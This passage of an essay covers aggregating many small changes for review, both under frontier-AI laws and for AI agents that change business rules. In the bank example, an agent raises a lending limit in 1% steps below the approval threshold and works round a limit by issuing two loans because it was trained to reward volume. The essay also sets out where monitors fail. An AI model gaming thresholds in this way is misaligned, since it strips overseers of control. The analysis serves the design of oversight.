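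California has a separate duty that covers later changes. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or, in the Act's words, a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It may publish the report at the same time as the release and needs no approval.

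The Act does not define "substantially modified". A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. Whether small changes are counted together depends on the baseline the framework uses. If a developer compares each release with the previous one, it could release a slightly more capable version every month for two years and never publish another report. If it compares each release with the version covered by its last report, as the FDA advises for devices, the small changes are counted together. Either reading seems to fit the wording.

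Leaving the definition to developers means that a developer that wants few reports can write a test that few changes will meet. The developer does have to publish its test and comply with it, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't. The approach also has some advantages, because models change quickly and nobody yet knows which measurement would work best.

Some of the Act's duties don't depend on any change to a model. A large developer has to review its framework at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, it must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company.

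### The European Union and New York

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also adds up computing power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra testing and safeguards, if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, so a provider can't restart the count by renaming an updated version.

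The Act has different rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. After a "substantial modification", the provider must reassess the system or have it reassessed, depending on the type of system. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The exemption for planned changes is similar to the FDA's change plans. The definition refers to "a change", so it is unclear how it applies to twenty updates that affect compliance only in combination. A cautious provider would compare the system with the version last assessed, since compliance depends on what the system does now.

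Many companies also fine-tune general-purpose models that others built. The Commission's guidelines treat such a company as the provider of the modified model if the change significantly alters what the model can do or the systemic risk it poses. The rough test is whether the change takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other models. The company's duties as a provider generally cover only what it changed.

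It is unclear how the one-third test applies to a series of changes. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the threshold is 1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A company fine-tunes it four times, using 0.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each time. Each round uses about 13% of the original amount, which is below the threshold, but the four together use 53%. The guidelines refer to "the modification", which could mean each round or all of the company's work on the model. Adding up the rounds seems to fit the Commission's aim better, because all four affect the people who use the final model.

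The choice of baseline also matters when the changes come from different companies. Suppose one company adds 0.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> to the original model, and a second company takes the result and adds 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If the second company measures its work against the first developer's model, it is over the limit of 1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If it measures against the version it received, which took 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the limit is 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> and the company is under it. The two companies would then have supplied 41% of the computing power in the final model without either becoming a provider. This resembles unrelated neighbours building on the same marsh, except that the later company can at least find out what model it is modifying.

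New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have kept a running total for each developer as well as each model, and covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. But only models above a size threshold counted toward this total, so a company could have stayed outside the Act by training several medium-sized models instead of one large one. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

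### Reviews after a change and reviews by date

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, formerly used a running total in its safety policy. Under the version it adopted in October 2024, it would fully assess a model that was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. The trigger was either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

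The first trigger worked like the FDA's comparison with the last cleared version. If Anthropic had built three models in a row, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before, they would have had 1.8, 3.24 and 5.83 times the effective compute of the last assessed model, so the third would have needed a full assessment. The second trigger was based on elapsed time because Anthropic had no good way to measure the effect of accumulated fine-tuning. In February 2026 the company replaced this policy with one based on periodic risk reports, which consider its models and safeguards together.

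A review by date doesn't require anyone to decide whether a change is large, and developers can't escape it by splitting a change into smaller ones. But a dangerous change can stay in use until the next review. A running total can catch such a change at once, but only if someone measures the change correctly. In the invented figures below, a reviewer wants to examine a product once its risk has risen by 10, and the review by date takes place every six months.

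| What happens to the product | Review triggered by a running total of 10 | Review every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rises by 3 a month and the developer measures it correctly | After 4 months, when risk has risen by 12 | After 6 months, when risk has risen by 18 |
| Risk rises by 3 a month but the developer records only half of it | After 7 months, when risk has risen by 21 | After 6 months, when risk has risen by 18 |
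| Risk rises by 15 in the first month and the developer measures it correctly | After 1 month | After 6 months, although the danger began 5 months earlier |

Holding a review when the running total reaches its threshold or the calendar date arrives, whichever comes first, costs a little more and gives the better result in each row. It also limits how much a developer gains by understating its changes. In the second row, a developer that recorded only a tenth of the increase would put off the running-total review for almost three years but could not put off the calendar review.

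A developer can check a running total quickly if it has a reliable measure, as nuclear plant owners do. For AI models, computing power is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, while tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant but harder to turn into one number. Scheduled reviews are more useful when the measure is poor, so AI companies have reason to rely on them more than nuclear plants do, at least for now. Once better measures exist, regulators have reason to be wary of a policy that relies on scheduled reviews alone.

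The timing of a review also matters less if the review can't block the change. An owner who exceeds the NRC's limits may be unable to make the change, and a manufacturer can't legally sell a significantly changed device until the FDA clears it. A Californian developer that publishes an accurate report on time and follows its own framework can release the model whatever the report contains. Counting changes correctly in California therefore determines when the public learns about them, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

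## Reviewing many small changes made by AI systems

AI systems also make changes themselves to program code, business rules, budgets and records. Many of these systems are agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps and can act on other software, for example by editing a file or sending a payment. A manager could check any one change, but few organisations have the staff to check them all, and many changes look too small to deserve a separate review.

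The best figures come from software companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the company concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

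*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, which provided its records but took no part in the analysis. By April 2026 the developers were proposing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, but the company had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

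The median change at this company grew from 35 lines to 61, and changes of ten lines or fewer became less common. So the study shows that reviewers ran short of time, but not that anyone was splitting work into pieces. It also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, since developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before. But people usually reverse a change because it broke something, so that figure might never reflect sixty changes that each work as intended but together take a business in a direction nobody chose.

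### Influence lost by increments

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and governments in small steps. The paper contends that these institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers who can afford to buy things. As AI replaces people in each role, that dependence weakens. Each replacement may be sensible for whoever makes it, since a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Humanity could lose control this way without any AI system planning to take power, and even while each does what its users ask.

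This would be accumulation on a very large scale, and a test of purpose would miss it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent or event.

One objection is that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, argues that society will understand the process much better once it is under way, and could use powerful AI to help respond. It also argues that probably not everyone would lose power. Some people would still earn income from capital, so unless AI systems pursued aims of their own, a small group of people would probably end up in charge. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback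 that slows it, such as organised resistance.

These are good reasons to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. But people can respond to a gradual problem only if somebody notices it, and that requires comparing the present with a much earlier state, as with the factories on the river. Noticing may not be enough, because a company that sees the danger still has competitors. There is also no agreed measure of human influence over an economy, so aggregation rules can do little directly about Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. They can do more inside a single organisation, where the changes are quantified.

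### A lending limit that rises 1% at a time

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent adjust the maximum size of its unsecured small-business loans, which starts at $10,000. A credit manager must approve any single change larger than 1%. The agent raises the limit by 1% on each of the 60 working days in a quarter. The increases compound, so the limit ends at $10,000 × 1.01<sup>60</sup>, or about $18,167, an 82% increase that no manager has approved.

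Now suppose the bank also tracks the total change and requires a manager's approval before the limit moves more than 10% from the last approved value. After nine rises the limit is $10,937, an increase of 9.4%. The tenth would take it to $11,046, an increase of 10.5%, so the agent has to ask. If the managers agree every time, the limit still reaches $18,167, but they will have considered it six times. Each approval resets the baseline, as it did for the heart monitor, so the bank would be wise to set a fixed ceiling too. A ceiling of $15,000 would stop the forty-first rise whatever the managers had approved.

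*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that access controls can bar an agent from a category of actions but can't stop a harmful sequence of permitted ones, and proposes judging each new action against everything that came before it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also treats checks on individual actions as necessary but incomplete. Nobody seems to have applied the legal tests for splitting to AI agents, so the comparison below is a new argument that critics haven't tested.

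| Legal test | Applied to the sixty rises | Does it stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | One agent made them all | Yes, but ten copies making six rises each would stay at 6.2% apiece |
| Time window of one day, as for cash | One rise a day | No |
| Time window of twenty working days | Twenty rises, or 22% | Yes, but an agent that made nine rises in each window would still add 31% in a quarter |
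| Dependence | Each rise brings in some business without the next | No |
| Common plan | Nobody wrote down a target of $18,167 | Probably not |
| Purpose to avoid | Steps of exactly 1% look suspicious, but a program that always took the largest permitted step would produce them too | Unclear |
| Combined effect | The bank can lose 82% more on a single loan | Yes |

Time windows are a weaker safeguard for changes made by AI agents than in merger law, where waiting is expensive. An agent loses very little by pausing for eleven days. It can also make sixty changes in a minute, so a window that suits human working habits may be far too long or far too short.

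The dependence test fails here because a limit of $10,100 is useful to the bank whether or not it is later raised to $10,201, just as the first road towards the marsh was useful on its own. The test can still help in reviewing AI systems, because other kinds of change do rely on each other, and software can check this more easily than a judge could.

### Identity, knowledge and purpose

Officials can find out who bought shares in a company, but it is less clear what counts as the same AI agent. A bank may run ten copies of an agent at once, each starting every morning with no memory of the day before. Its vendor may replace the model halfway through the quarter, or a second vendor's agent may have access to the same setting. Copies of one model may also work for rival banks, and one manager may use two different models.

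Officials could treat all the agents that one bank runs as the same person, but this approach fails when a task crosses between companies. An article in Fortune (2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt when its user had asked it only to find one. The task runs across different companies' systems, and each company can verify only the part it sees. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for a user to keep real-time records of what they do. If Congress passed the bill, these records would help to connect the steps.

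Counting changes by what they affect is simpler than counting them by agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes applying controls at the point where an agent's action has an irreversible effect, and leaving its planning alone. On that approach, the running total covers all changes to the lending limit, whichever agent makes them. Ten copies that make six rises each then count toward the same total as a single agent would, and nobody has to decide whether they are one agent or ten.

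The running total has to account for requests that agents make at the same time. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to spend 1 more. Each request is allowed on its own, but together they would bring spending to 11. Similarly, two agents could check the lending limit after its eighth rise, when it is up 8.3%. Each would find that one more rise brings the increase to 9.4%, but both rises would bring it to 10.5%. The bank can prevent this by reserving room in the total for the first request before it considers the second.

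Tests that depend on knowledge, like the daily count of a customer's cash, work badly for AI systems. A bank whose AI agents keep no memory could truthfully say that none of them knew about the others' changes. The stricter rule for casinos is a better model. Applied to AI, it would make the bank responsible for the total in its records, whichever agent or employee had looked at them.

Purpose is even harder to establish. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, criminal law traditionally targets whoever operates a technology, but generative AI can produce results that its creator didn't intend. Perhaps training rewarded the lending agent for increasing the volume of loans, and 1% was the largest step it could take. Or perhaps each morning's copy of the agent had a reasonable argument for one small increase. Neither case requires a plan to reach $18,167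 or to avoid the credit manager. The agent may write out reasons for each change, but these are weak evidence because a model's explanation doesn't always match what produced its answer. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* adds that someone could manipulate an agent into reaching an approval through steps that each look innocent.

If a sales director tells the agent to use small steps so that the credit managers won't notice, he is splitting the change in the ordinary sense, and the bank can discipline him for it. The bank can send the change for review without proving that anyone meant to hide it.

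### Better records than a court has

In *Penrod* and *McDonald's Restaurants*, judges had to work out from testimony what the sellers had intended years earlier. The bank could list all sixty rises in seconds, with the time, the old value, the new value, the agent's instructions and the data it used. Such a record makes it far easier to apply a test that looks at the whole series.

The bank has to design for this in advance. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit-decision system in which separate agents handle customers, underwriting, compliance and legal questions, and an automatic process rewrites the agents' instructions. A rewritten instruction can't take effect until the system has logged it. The record covers each named task separately, such as checking who really owns a business that applies for a loan.

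Even a complete log can mislead if the meaning of its entries changes. Suppose that in March "lending limit" meant the most a customer could owe, and in April an agent redefined it as the most a customer could borrow in a single loan. The log would show $10,000 in both months, although a customer with two loans could now owe $20,000. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) recommends keeping every version of a definition unaltered and linking each record to the version in force at the time. The agents should also be unable to edit the log.

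### Comparing with the last reviewed version

The running total works well for a lending limit because the limit is a number, but many of the rules that agents change are written in words. For example, "ask for two recent payslips" might become "ask for recent payslips" and then "ask for evidence of income". The bank can't measure these edits as percentages, but it can compare their results. It can keep the last version that a manager approved, run that version and the current one on the same 1,000 past applications, and require a review once they disagree on more than, say, 30.

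Checking only limits and profits may not reveal that a trading program has changed. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) models a program that chooses the size of each trade within a fixed limit and, partway through, begins to react much more strongly to trading costs. It never exceeds its limit, and its profits may even look better, but a measure of how much it has staked on reacting to costs rises from 0.10 in the version the firm validated to 0.53. Although these figures come from a simulated rule, not a real trading desk, they show why a reviewer needs the earlier version for comparison.

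A fixed set of past applications becomes an unreliable test if the bank reuses it too often. Suppose an automatic process tries twenty variants of a harmful change, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The credit system in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* guards against this by keeping some cases and a later period of data out of the approval test.

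Comparing each rule separately with its own approved version can also miss a large combined effect. Suppose agents raise the average loan by 9%, accept 9% more applicants and loosen the checks enough that the share of borrowers who default rises by 9%. Each change stays below a 10% limit, but the bank's expected losses rise by about 30%, because 1.09<sup>3</sup> is 1.295. To control its losses, a bank should therefore track the total change in expected losses, as nuclear plant owners do for the risk of core damage, as well as the total change in each setting.

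Testing whether changes depend on each other is useful when two changes interact. In a hypothetical example, one change to a bank's rules might allow larger loans to businesses with confirmed income, while another accepts the applicant's own statement as confirmation. The bank reruns last year's applications under each version of the rules.

| Rules used | Increase in expected losses |
|---|---|
| Larger loans only | $20,000 |
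| Looser confirmation only | $10,000 |
| Both changes | $90,000 |

If the changes were unrelated, they would add $30,000. The other $60,000 comes from the combination, so a manager should review them together. The judges in the compressor case could only argue about how much the two projects relied on each other, but a bank can switch one change off and rerun last year's applications. The test is imperfect because those applicants applied under the old rules. Once dishonest applicants learn that the bank accepts their word, more of them will apply, and the old applications won't include them.

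All these comparisons cover only what the bank measures. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* calls it silent drift when a change improves the target but worsens something nobody is tracking. Losses might stay flat while the agents gradually stop lending in one district. The only real protection is a periodic review by someone free to look beyond the usual measures.

### Whether reviewers can cope

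A running total may seem to add work for people who are already overloaded. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns of "consent fatigue", in which users who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. A study by He and colleagues found something similar at their company, where the typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments as before but roughly twice as many approvals without any.

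A running total replaces many small reviews with a few larger ones. Suppose a bank's AI agents manage 50 settings and change each one every working day, making 3,000 changes a quarter. Checking each change for ten minutes would take 500 hours. Managers could instead spend an hour reviewing a setting whenever its net change reached 10%. If every setting moved steadily in one direction, that would require about 300 reviews, or 300 hours. Most settings probably go up and down, though. If only five moved steadily, managers would need 30 hours for 30 reviews and would have time to read the evidence.

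Aggregation can also speed up the review of related changes. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer, and the supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Reading 800 fixes one at a time would use up much of the time saved. A reviewer could instead treat them as one project, examine the method, read a sample and confirm that the errors had become rarer.

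A good total can hide a bad part, as with the cricket club's fence. If eight of the 800 fixes were harmful, a reviewer who read 40 at random would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of the eight. The reviewer would therefore need to choose the sample by risk, starting with fixes that touch payments or passwords.

Companies already use AI to check the rest. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful, but it would have missed the other two-thirds, and a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same errors. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* addresses a related risk, that a single AI judge supplies both the goal of the changes and the evidence that they are safe. Its design takes both from records with fixed right answers.

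The people who remain must be able to spot a bad change. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), on AI in regulated finance, recommends testing reviewers before automation begins, giving them regular practice on realistic cases and recertifying them, so that their oversight stays "competent rather than ceremonial". A bank could slip known bad changes into the queue and count how many its managers approve. If they approved most of them, lowering the threshold would give managers more changes to review, but they would probably still approve most of the bad ones.

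### Delays and workarounds

A running total will sometimes delay a change that is no worse than those before it, as with the twelfth factory on the river. If two teams' agents share a total, each team also has a reason to use up the allowance before the other does. Unlike the river authority, the bank can reverse earlier changes. A manager who looks at all ten rises may keep the tenth and undo the third. Software makes this easy, but lowering the limit again does not call back loans that the bank has already made.

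Managers can reduce the delay by adding up only changes that affect the same measure, so that changes to the lending limit don't hold up a spelling correction in a letter. They can also approve a range in advance, as the FDA does with its plans for changes to medical software. If they approve any limit between $9,000 and $12,000, the agent can adjust the limit after a good month without asking. Whether agents can safely move a limit in one direction without review depends on whom the rule protects. A bank that cut its lending limit by 1% a day for 60 working days would be offering small businesses little more than half as much credit as before.

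People can also see exactly what a running total leaves out. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that most definitions and thresholds in AI law are brittle because companies can relabel a system or alter its design slightly to fall just outside them. In the bank example, an agent that can't raise the limit on a loan may start offering customers two loans. It may do this without trying to evade the limit, since training that rewards lending volume will tend to strengthen any behaviour that increases volume without being counted. A total based on what each customer owes would count both loans, and a review on a fixed date gives managers a chance to find other gaps.

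Unlike legislators, the bank can also keep its threshold hidden from the agents, because software has no claim to fair warning or to rules it can plan around. It could draw a new threshold at random between 5% and 10% after each review, so that no fixed pattern of steps would stay safely below it. Employees and vendors would still be entitled to know that the bank counts changes and what it counts, because they can lose their jobs or contracts over the result.
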